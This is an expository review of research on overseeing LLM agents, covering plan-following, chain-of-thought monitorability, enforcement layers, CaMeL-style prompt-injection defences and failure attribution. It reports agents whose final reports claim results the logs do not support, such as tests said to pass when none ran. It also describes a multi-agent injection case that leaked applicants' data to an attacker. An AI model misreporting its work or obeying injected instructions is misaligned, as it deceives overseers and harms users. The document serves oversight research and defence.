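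All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. The rule partly explains this bias, because when it requires a raise, any other action is more cautious. An overseer could still use such a consistent bias to predict the agent's errors. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An agent that states one rule and acts on another is hard to oversee even if it plays well, and a good player might sometimes be right to ignore this rule because it is a crude guide to poker.

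### Asking an agent to state its situation

If a fixed field makes the decision easier to read, developers might add another where the agent states its view of its situation. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, tested whether this second field also improves the decision. The task was to decide whether an assistant should use a stored memory about its user, ignore it, update it or ask the user. They wrote 40 scenarios, each in four versions with the same user request but different histories, so each version had a different right answer.

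They compared five prompts:

1. Choose one of the four responses.
2. Read definitions of four states a memory can be in, such as out of date, and then choose.
3. Name the state, and then choose.
4. Name the state, give a reason, and then choose.
5. Name only the state, and let code convert it into a choice.

Naming the state barely improved accuracy. Compared with the first prompt, the third raised it from 44.0% to 44.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 54.8% to 58.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, and neither gain was statistically significant. Providing only the definitions raised accuracy more, by 9 and 5 points, possibly because they closely paraphrased the four choices.

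In a separate test, the researchers supplied the state, and the models were about 15 points more accurate when it was correct than when it was wrong. But when the models had to name the state themselves first, Llama matched the intended state only 42% of the time and GPT-OSS 56%. A field like this can therefore influence a model's choice and still mislead anyone who reads it as a description of the situation.

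Adding the field also changed which mistakes the models made. Llama asked the user a question in 15% of the cases that called for one, but in under 1% when it had to name the state. For GPT-OSS, the figure rose from 11% to 16%. Adding a field to make an agent easier to inspect may therefore make it less likely to consult anyone, and developers would need to test for that. The scenarios were artificial, and Chen and colleagues tested only the choice of response, not what an assistant would go on to do.

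Written fields and reasoning can show only what a model writes down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, describes models solving much harder maths problems without written working. OpenAI researchers reported in November 2026 that this ability grows as pretraining improves. Even reasoning that looks complete may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether any steps are missing, but leaves faithfulness to other tests.

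### How long a plan keeps its influence

People usually approve a plan before the run starts, so it matters whether the plan still affects the agent several steps later. To study this, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes before it writes each action. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan request and the model's reply removed, and recorded the hidden states again.

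The difference between the two was measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second, about a quarter as much. It fell proportionally more in a smaller Llama model, from 0.382 to 0.068.

The model hadn't necessarily forgotten the plan. The replayed history included the agent's earlier thoughts and actions, which the plan had already shaped, so the second action could reflect the plan even in the version without it. Removing the plan also shortened the history, which can change the hidden states by itself. Because Mehta and Datta discarded the actions the model produced in the replay, the distances don't show whether it would have acted differently. In an exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before each action,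 the distance grew during the run instead of shrinking.

The study also examined 31 runs in which a language model judged that the agent had departed from its plan. On average, the distance fell below 0.05 about four and a half steps before the first departure. This drop would be useful as an early warning only if the distance stayed higher in runs that kept to the plan, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

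A separate test shortened the agent's history by deleting older messages. The agent's success rate was 57% with the full history, 22% with only its instructions and the four latest messages, and 21% when it also kept the plan. The agent seems to have needed the record of what it had seen and done far more than the plan.

Reminding agents of a plan has had mixed results. Repeating the plan made almost no difference in 30 household tasks, but Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that periodic reminders reduced plan violations and improved success in coding tasks. Coding tasks may be long enough for reminders to matter, and the researchers had chosen the plan the coding agents were following. The effect probably depends on the plan's quality, since reminding an agent of a bad plan could make things worse.

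### What agents report afterwards

When a run ends, most users read the agent's summary instead of its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared plans, logs and final reports in 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 actions. It sorted the contents of all three into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured how far each run diverged from its plan:

divergence = 1 − (length of the longest sequence found in both, in the same order) / (number of planned steps)

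Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, but only reads and runs. The longest sequence shared by the plan and the actions has two steps, so the divergence is one third. The average divergence across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan was 0.36, and agents never carried out 28% of their planned steps.

Both figures are rough. Only the type of action has to match, so a plan to edit one file counts as followed even if the agent edits a different one. This makes agents look more faithful than they are. But a language model extracted the plans, and a hand check found that about a fifth of the steps it listed weren't in the agent's text, so an agent can appear to abandon a step it never planned.

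The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is not a fault in itself, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A bigger problem is that some reports claimed results that the log didn't support. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge its code), but the log contained no such action. A hand check of 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log found support for only 36. The share of all claims with support is probably higher, because this sample left out the claims that the rules could match. A language model that checked the same 99 claims accepted 66, which suggests that developers should test a model before relying on it to catch unsupported claims.

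The study also found that reports resembled the plan more, relative to the log, when the run had diverged further from the plan. Part of this pattern follows from how the study measured it. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log unless the run diverged. Comparing real reports with randomly shuffled ones would show how much of the pattern comes from the measurement. Any remaining pattern would be worrying, because reports would then be least informative about the runs that changed course.

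### Whether detecting departures is enough

Defenders of written plans can reply that a plan can be useful even if the agent doesn't follow it perfectly. Overseers can compare the run with the plan, and if software can detect departures, people can review only those. This would be much better than reading a whole log, and it would work even if nobody knew why the agent had departed from the plan.

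The weakness of this reply is that departures are so common. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs do serious harm, and that agents depart from their plans in 90% of the harmful runs and 70% of the others. A perfect detector of departures would flag 704 runs, of which 18 were harmful. That is about one in 39, hardly better than the one in 50 expected from picking runs at random, and people who have to review hundreds of harmless runs will probably stop reading them closely.

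The coding sessions suggest this worry is realistic. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later if the run had diverged further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures are presumably sensible responses to something the agent discovered while working.

A detector could try to avoid flagging sensible departures from a plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a language model that scores how well a run followed its plan, and gives full marks if the agent had to replan and then followed the new plan exactly. But the scoring model has to judge whether replanning was necessary, which is often the hardest part. An agent could also make almost any action look planned by revising its plan first.

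Flagging only departures that could do lasting damage seems more promising. About 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. That is roughly one for every five sessions, few enough for a developer to check each against the plan. The check has to use the log, since the agent's report leaves out most actions and sometimes includes ones that never happened. It also has to happen before the command runs. Software that can pause a command for this check could also refuse it, and the agent would then have to follow the plan.

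## What happens when the control structure is enforced

When software blocks any action that violates the control structure, overseers depend less on the agent's obedience and more on the structure being correct.

### Showing, directing and refusing

Zhang, Kweon and Han compared weaker and stronger forms of control in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. They gave an agent a plan for a procurement project that listed its steps and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and changed some prerequisites. The script also contained traps, such as mentioning a finished step again without ordering a redo. A project succeeded only if the agent carried out every required step exactly once, redid steps when the user explicitly ordered it, and did nothing else.

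The agent worked under four conditions:

- Transcript: it had only the plan and the conversation.
- Checklist: each turn also displayed an accurate list of which steps were done, blocked or cancelled.
- Directives: code matched the request to a step and added an instruction, for example that the step was already done and the agent should not redo it.
- Enforcement: the agent got the same directives, and code also refused to record any step that the task's state ruled out.

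The table shows the share of ten-step projects that succeeded, with 128 projects in each cell.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always accurate, but it helped much less than directives. In one run, the agent replied that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it again. Zhang and colleagues also replayed the moments when the user mentioned a finished step, changing only what the agent saw at that turn. The larger model repeated the step in 21% of replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist and 1% with a directive. It seems to have needed the conclusion stated explicitly, because it often checked a step's prerequisites but not whether the step was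 still due.

The gap between directives and enforcement is less certain than it looks in the table. Agents sometimes quoted a booking code while declining to do the work, and the main scoring counted these replies as doing the work. With such replies counted as refusals, the gap was no longer statistically significant for the larger model. The gap also nearly disappeared when the agents used real tools instead of writing booking codes. The larger model succeeded in 96% of those projects with directives and 98% with enforcement, and the smaller model succeeded in 88% with either.

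### Why the state matters more than obedience

Scores under enforcement barely differed between models, because the code blocked most of the models' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a script that attempted every request and kept no memory. With the enforcement code in place, the script succeeded in every project when the code had the exact task state, and in 99% when a language model had compiled the state from the plan. A high score under enforcement is therefore weak evidence that the agent has good judgement.

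When the control structure is enforced, an agent's success is much better evidence that the state is correct. In a test that corrupted the state at random, by marking unfinished steps as done or deleting prerequisites, success fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 errors per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. If a step is wrongly marked as done, the code refuses it when the user asks for it, so even a perfectly obedient agent fails.

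In the main experiment, the agent's own model recorded the original steps almost perfectly when it compiled the state, but recorded changes less accurately. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, recorded a dropped prerequisite correctly in only 68% of projects. These mistakes rarely affected the result, but similar ones could matter much more in another task. Overseers can at least inspect a compiled state before the agent starts work, which is far easier than predicting what a model will do on every turn.

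### How the check works

An enforcement layer sits between the model and its tools. It typically works as follows:

1. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as the name of a tool and its inputs.
2. Before the tool runs, the layer works out which step the action would perform.
3. It looks up the relevant history, such as which steps are complete and whether anyone has given approval.
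4. It compares the action with each rule that applies.
5. If the rules allow the action, the tool runs. Otherwise, the layer refuses it, or pauses to ask a person.
6. The layer updates its record once it has evidence that the action took place.

The last step prevents an agent from advancing the task just by claiming to have done something. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a step counted as done only when the agent produced a valid code for it with the current work-order number.

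Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal version of this check. They write each rule *j* as a function

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* the path of steps it has completed, and *s\** the action it proposes. Σ is a shared record of what other agents have done, which a rule may need if two agents must not combine their information. The result is the probability that the action would violate the rule, and for most practical rules it is simply 0 or 1.

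One rule requires a high-risk agent to get human approval before any external action. The function equals 1 if *s\** is external and *P* contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent reads a customer database, writes a report and proposes to email it to another company. The layer blocks the email. If a person approves after the report is written, the layer allows it. An ordinary list of permissions can't distinguish these cases, because the agent may read the database and send email in both.

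The layer can check each action without rereading the whole path. For this rule, it can store a single value that records whether an approval has occurred, and update it as the agent works. Kaptein and colleagues also require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each decision.

To combine the rules, they calculate

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

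and treat *v* as the probability that the action violates at least one of them. If any rule returns 1, then *v* is 1. For results in between, the formula assumes that the rules are independent. Two rules that each return 0.3 give 0.51, but if both respond to the same underlying risk, the true figure could be as low as 0.3.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its guarantee holds only if every action passes through the layer. An agent that can write and run code might contact an email server directly instead of using the email tool, and Kaptein and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

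### Task success and flexibility

Enforcement can improve an agent's work as well as its safety, but only if the agent often makes mistakes that the rules can detect. Zhang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, where agents handle customer service requests under a company's policy. When code enforced the airline policy, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, a gain of 15 points (95% interval: 4 to 26). But showing the agent the state, without enforcement, raised it to 52%. Qwen3.6-35B rarely tried to break the policy, and enforcement made no difference.

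Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises from a cue that it is time to act on an earlier intention. Recognising the cue requires interpreting free text, so the enforcement code had to rely on a model's judgement too. The strictest version refused about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, and 17 of those were correct. The agent scored 55%, compared with 63% with the transcript alone and 72% when it could see the record.

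*FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests a system with users who depart from the workflow, which is what critics of fixed workflows worry about most. The system handles tasks such as booking a hospital appointment. Some of its controllers advise the model about which steps are available, and others block a step whose prerequisites are missing. The simulated users changed their minds, jumped ahead or avoided the agent's questions. With GPT-4o on the team's own dataset, FlowAgent completed 32% of these conversations, compared with 18% for the best agent that had the workflow only as text. On two public datasets, it completed 10% compared with 5%, and 7% compared with 4%.

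Blocking steps did not make FlowAgent less flexible than a text-only agent. Both coped badly with users who departed from the workflow, and FlowAgent's success rate with them was less than half the 68% it achieved when users followed the workflow. Shi and colleagues didn't test a conventional flowchart system, which might have been much more rigid.

They also removed the controllers in stages. On their own dataset, success fell from 57% to 56% without the blocking controllers, and to 44% without the advisory ones as well. One public dataset showed a similar pattern, but on the other, nearly all of the loss came from removing the blocking controllers. These figures have no error estimates, but they are broadly consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that telling an agent what the state implies provides much of the benefit of enforcing it.

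Flexibility also depends on which transitions the structure permits. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) compared three arrangements, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. A single agent chose its own actions. A forward-only graph let the agent repeat its current subtask or move on, but never return to an earlier one. A fully connected graph let a model send the agent from any subtask to any other. The table shows success rates, with the average number of tool calls per successful run in brackets.

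| Task | Single agent | Forward-only graph | Fully connected graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft (crafting items in a set order, medium depth) | 83% (16) | 61% (26) | 72% (22) |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 34% (13) | 44% (35) | 57% (29) |
| Finance-Agent (research questions) | 12% (3) | 11% (3) | 15% (6) |

In ALFWorld, an agent may have to search several rooms and return to an earlier subtask, so a ban on going back blocks useful work. The crafting tasks mostly require the right steps in order, and the single agent did best on them with the fewest calls. On the finance questions, every arrangement failed most of the time, probably because the agents couldn't find or interpret the right evidence.

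Gharzeddine and Saab also sent the agent to a random wrong subtask half of the time. In the crafting tasks shown above, the fully connected graph kept 94% of its normal success but needed 3.4 extra calls. A version with subtasks written for each task kept only 34%. Detailed routes may therefore be more fragile, even if they look more precise to an overseer.

Two other studies found that giving control to ordinary code improved performance. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model helped run a simulated care home with 30 residents. When fixed formulas adjusted the services using the model's assessments of the residents, average loneliness ended 11.7% lower than when the model set the services itself.

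The formulas had an advantage that has little to do with being explicit. They could increase home visits but never reduce them. Visits reached the maximum in every run, and the simulation attached no cost to them. A fixed policy of maximum visits from the first day might have done even better, but Zhong and colleagues tested only a fixed policy with moderate settings. Their results come from just four simulated populations.

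In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a program control a computer-use agent's loops and branches, and called the model only for judgements. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent completed 86.8% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The systems may have differed in other ways, so the control structure may not explain the whole gap. Qi and colleagues also concede that a model may direct exploratory work better than a program, since nobody knows the right steps in advance.

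### Fixing the program before reading the data

The strictest form of enforcement fixes the agent's possible actions before the agent sees any untrusted information. This defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CaMeL, in 2025.

CaMeL uses two models. One receives the user's request but not the untrusted data, and writes a program for the task. The other processes the data but has no tools. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore affect the wording of a summary or which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new action.

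*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later tested CaMeL with five models on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent delegated to specialists. But applying CaMeL to each agent lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average. One difficulty is that the model has to write code to process data it hasn't seen. To get even reasonable results, the researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format.

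The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a plan has to cover many possible screens, so writing it accounts for most of the cost.

Enforcement doesn't always increase the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) an agent uses. *CapLite* (2026), a prompt-injection defence for small models, used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. CapLite doesn't require the model to write its own security rules, yet it completed as many tasks as CaMeL and let no attacks through. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, enforcement also used no more tokens than the plain transcript, partly because directives led to shorter replies, while the checklist used 34% to 58% more.

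### What changes with stronger models

CaMeL lowered the scores of more capable models by less. The two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, while the other three lost about 27. Better models probably write programs that anticipate more of what the data might contain.

However, stronger models may also need enforcement less. In a separate set of 949 attacks per model, undefended agents running on GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's instruction 36% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. With CaMeL on each agent, the rate was 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and zero for the other two. CaMeL therefore had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 on this test, although it reduced task success.

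Enforcement can still be useful for strong models. Zero successes in 949 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, and an attacker who adapts to the model may do better than a fixed list of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which adaptive attackers succeeded against every frontier model. A proof that hidden instructions can't add an action holds regardless of which attacks have been tried.

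The case for enforcement weakens faster for ordinary mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in Zhang and colleagues' study, completed 16 of 32 projects when it used reasoning but the plan didn't say that each step should happen only once. After they added a sentence saying so, it completed all 32 from the transcript alone. Without reasoning, it completed only 11 even with that sentence.

Qi and colleagues reply that even a stronger model makes occasional errors, which compound over long tasks. These errors matter less if the agent can notice and correct them, but some actions can't be undone. There is still little evidence on how much enforcement hinders strong models. Gharzeddine and Saab mostly used a weak model because stronger ones left less room to see the workflow's effect.

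### Following the steps without doing the work

A workflow can confirm that an agent passed through each stage without confirming that it did anything useful there. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software security audit in which an agent had to find a hidden flaw that would let someone bypass a login. In one arrangement, a workflow controlled movement between stages but relied on the agent's own report that it had completed each one. The agent converted the program into 25,232 readable files, included only 19 of them in its analysis, and missed the flaw.

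StateGate instead checked the files the agent produced at each stage and sent the agent back with a list of anything missing. It also gave the agent only the instructions and tools for the current stage. The agent produced 178 files, analysed all of them and found the flaw. The run took 67 minutes, compared with 80 for the other workflow.

This was a single task, and Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the agent may have been lucky. They also argue mathematically that compliance doesn't fall as the agent's history gets longer. They give the chance that all *m* checks work as (1 − δ)ᵐ, where δ is the chance that one check gives the wrong result. This equals 1 only if the checks never fail.

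Evidence that an agent did the work also doesn't show that it did the work well. An agent could satisfy a rule that counts notes by writing a superficial one about each file. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can make an agent examine code but can't make it understand the code.

### Wrong and incomplete rules

Even a correct rule can fail if the enforcement layer misidentifies the action. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, a model matched the user's requests to steps almost perfectly, partly because the requests used standard wording. When another model rephrased them, accuracy fell to about 98%. One request for "the major equipment acquisition" was matched to the wrong equipment step.

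That small drop reduced success from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% under directives. The transcript condition didn't get worse. Each project had 19 requests to match, so even at 98% accuracy, at least one mistake per project is fairly likely. After a mistake, the code returned a false message that the step was blocked or already done, and the agent obeyed it.

An agent can also get around the rules without intending to. In the test with real tools, when the user requested a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites and then did the step. The rules allowed each action when it happened, but the user hadn't asked for the prerequisites. A stricter rule that allowed only the requested step raised success from 88% to 96%.

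Kaptein and colleagues' approval rule has a similar gap. As written, it only requires an approval somewhere in the path, so permission to send one harmless email would also allow every later external action. A safer rule would tie each approval to a particular recipient and message.

A system of agents can also be insecure even when each agent is secure on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database the system used. The lead agent treated the database contents as untrusted, but included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

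This was an interface error like the ones in driving systems, because the message between the agents didn't record which part was untrusted. The researchers fixed it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack in their tests succeeded after that.

### Policies that disappear from the context

A rule that exists only as text can be lost before the agent acts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens long histories by deleting or summarising older messages. Suppose an early message tells a coding agent not to delete release files unless a check has passed. The software may drop that message or shorten it to something like "clean up files when appropriate", which would let the agent delete release files without the check.

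Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, placed a policy early in recorded agent histories and simulated longer histories. One setting in the AutoGen framework dropped the policy once other text reached 75% of the available space. Policies in a protected part of the context remained there in every test.

The practical danger is uncertain. The original recordings used at most 11% of the available space, so no policy was close to being lost. In a separate test of 90 runs, no model proposed an unsafe action, even in runs where policies were missing or damaged. A model may behave safely without the policy because nothing in the task led it toward the unsafe action.

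Code outside the model's context can enforce a rule even if the model can't read it. The model may propose more forbidden actions when it can't see the rule, though, and the code must then refuse them. For policies that have to be in the context, Santos-Grueiro recommends checking before each decision that all of them fit, and stopping if they don't. An agent system without this check continued with some policies missing in 25 of 48 tests with too little context space. Adding the check made it stop in all 25.

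### Refusing legitimate actions

Stopping is safe only if the agent's work can wait. A layer that refused everything would prevent all violations but make the agent useless. Zhang and colleagues examined 68 cases in which the larger model, under enforcement, failed to complete a step it should have completed. In 35 of them, the code had wrongly marked the step as blocked. The agent could not contest these errors, but a simple consistency check could detect every project that had one. The developers could then switch those projects to directives, which an agent can override.

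Users may not realize that anything was refused. In the original design, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, after it had already replied to the user. In 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, its reply read as if the work had been done. With an added notice in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 refusals, and the agent completed just as many projects.

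## Whether records reveal which step failed

An agent can obey every enforced rule and still fail. Splitting the system into named parts can help people find the cause, because each log entry then carries the name of the part that produced it. Such a log helped investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe, but in tests on LLM agents, names alone have been a poor guide to which step caused a failure.

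### The first visible error and the decisive one

Suppose a company's team of agents has to report, in dollars, what a supplier charged in March 2026. It reports the wrong figure, and its log looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the retriever for the supplier's March 2026 invoices |
| 2 | Retriever | Returns three numbered invoices |
| 3 | Analyst | Adds them up to €4,200 |
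| 4 | Analyst | Calls a currency converter, which times out |
| 5 | Analyst | Calls the converter again and gets $4,600 |
| 6 | Checker | Approves the total |
| 7 | Writer | Reports $4,600 |

The first visible error is the timeout at step 4, but it did no harm because the second call worked. The harmful mistake was at step 2, where the retriever returned invoices from March 2025. The log lists the invoice numbers but not the dates, so it doesn't show this mistake.

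In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. They score a judge, meaning whoever or whatever reads the log, on agent-level accuracy, the share of failures for which it names the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy, the share for which it names the step with the decisive mistake. If a retriever agent made the decisive mistake but acted ten times in the log, a judge could name the right agent and still pick the wrong step.

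### A poor start

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that answer questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and those 126 have logs of at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

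The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and step responsible for the failure, using three methods. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it judged one to be a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent, at 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Reading one step at a time was the most accurate way to identify the step, at 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

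Every system in the benchmark consisted of named agents, so naming the agents wasn't enough to locate a failure. Weak judgements can still be useful when combined. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which gives a developer a place to start.

### Better models and fuller records

Results have improved a good deal since then, both because models are better and because some logs contain more. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Who&When logs to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These logs still showed only what each agent produced, so any gain came from the models.

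Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead improved the record. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures and also records what each component received, how the system was configured and what its tools returned. They measured how much the judge's accuracy fell when they hid parts of this record.

| Change | Logs | Step-level accuracy before | Step-level accuracy after |
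|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to 2026 models | Who&When, short | 15–26% | 43–52% |
| GPT-4o to 2026 models | Who&When, long | 7–9% | 25–39% |
| Outputs only to full record | TraceElephant | 17% | 30% |
| Full record to full record with replay | TraceElephant | 30% | 33% |

The gain from better models is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages suggest that they tested about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Their best result on long logs, 39%, would then be 11 correct answers, and the true rate could be between about 24% and 58%. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

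Fuller records raised accuracy from 17% to 30%, a relative increase that Chen and colleagues report as 76%. The inputs mattered most, since accuracy fell to 19% when the researchers hid only the inputs and to 23% when they hid only the description of the system. They estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

The invoice example shows why logs should include inputs. Suppose the planner did request "March 2026 invoices", but the software that carries messages between agents shortened this to "March invoices". If the log records only outputs, the retriever appears to have ignored the year. Logging the retriever's input as well shows that it never received the year, so the developer should fix this interface error in the message-passing software, not in the retriever.

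Replay tests directly whether a mistake was decisive by rerunning the system from the suspect step with a correction and checking whether the result changes. However, it added only three points.

Chen and colleagues tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Zheng and colleagues used no full records, so it is unclear how far the two gains add up. They may overlap, since a better model can sometimes infer a missing input. Naming the exact step is also still harder than naming the agent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a marked gap between the two for every method it compared.

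Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, Chen and colleagues' judge located 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until many steps later.

None of these studies compares the same system with and without named parts. The closest evidence comes from TraceElephant, which includes a single coding agent and two teams of agents. With full records, step-level accuracy was 30% for the single agent and 31% for each team, so dividing the work among separate agents did not obviously make failures easier to locate. But the tasks differed, and the researchers had labelled the single agent's planning and tool use as separate components.

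Zheng and colleagues also suggest that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model. On short logs, the classifier found the failing step 48% of the time, while the model's answers were right at most 14% of the time. But the classifier had learned from labelled failures, and the model answered without these examples. The classifier may have picked up patterns specific to the benchmark, such as which kinds of step usually fail.

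### Whether one step is responsible

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently went through 289 logs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the other 56%. The experts sometimes disagreed about what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search first where another would accept starting with code.

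Some of this disagreement probably comes from how readily each expert marked a step, since the experts could mark as many as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked for a single step and found more agreement. Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent.

Experts can also disagree because they use different definitions. Suppose the checker in the invoice example is supposed to confirm the dates. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error is still at step 2, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues place it at step 6, where the system misses its chance to recover. Both answers are reasonable, but a developer would investigate a different agent under each, and a judge that is right on one benchmark would be wrong on the other.

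In et al. argue that models seemed bad at finding the failed step mainly because benchmarks accepted only one answer. They had each model read a log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model identified them as the failure, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their measure, nDCG, gives a ranking the most credit when the steps that all the experts marked are near the top, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models are much better than chance, but the long-log score is low enough that single-answer benchmarks can't be the whole explanation for their poor results.

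Researchers can also establish which step failed by causing the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. Even then, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

Developers who want to repair a system may not need to identify a single faulty step. Crash investigators routinely list contributing factors alongside a probable cause, and a short ranked list of steps would serve developers in the same way. In the invoice example, the developer could fix both the shortened message and the checker that did not flag the wrong year.

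### What a record has to contain

A long log can still omit the entries an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that emails a customer's private information to the wrong person. The log shows that the agent read the customer's record and sent the email. It doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, or that a person approved the second version. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or got round them.

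They also prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it records. For instance, a log that omits approvals can't show whether the agent obtained approval before sending an email.

Existing logs can lack the information needed to check a safety rule. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general safety rules to recorded runs from public benchmarks. The rules flagged 72% of the attack sequences in one dataset, but also 29% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to the logs, which rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. As a result, a rule about what must happen before a risky action mostly just flagged risky actions.

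The record also has to show who gave the agent its task. If one agent delegates work to another and the second agent's tool leaks data, a log of the tool call alone leaves out the first agent's part.

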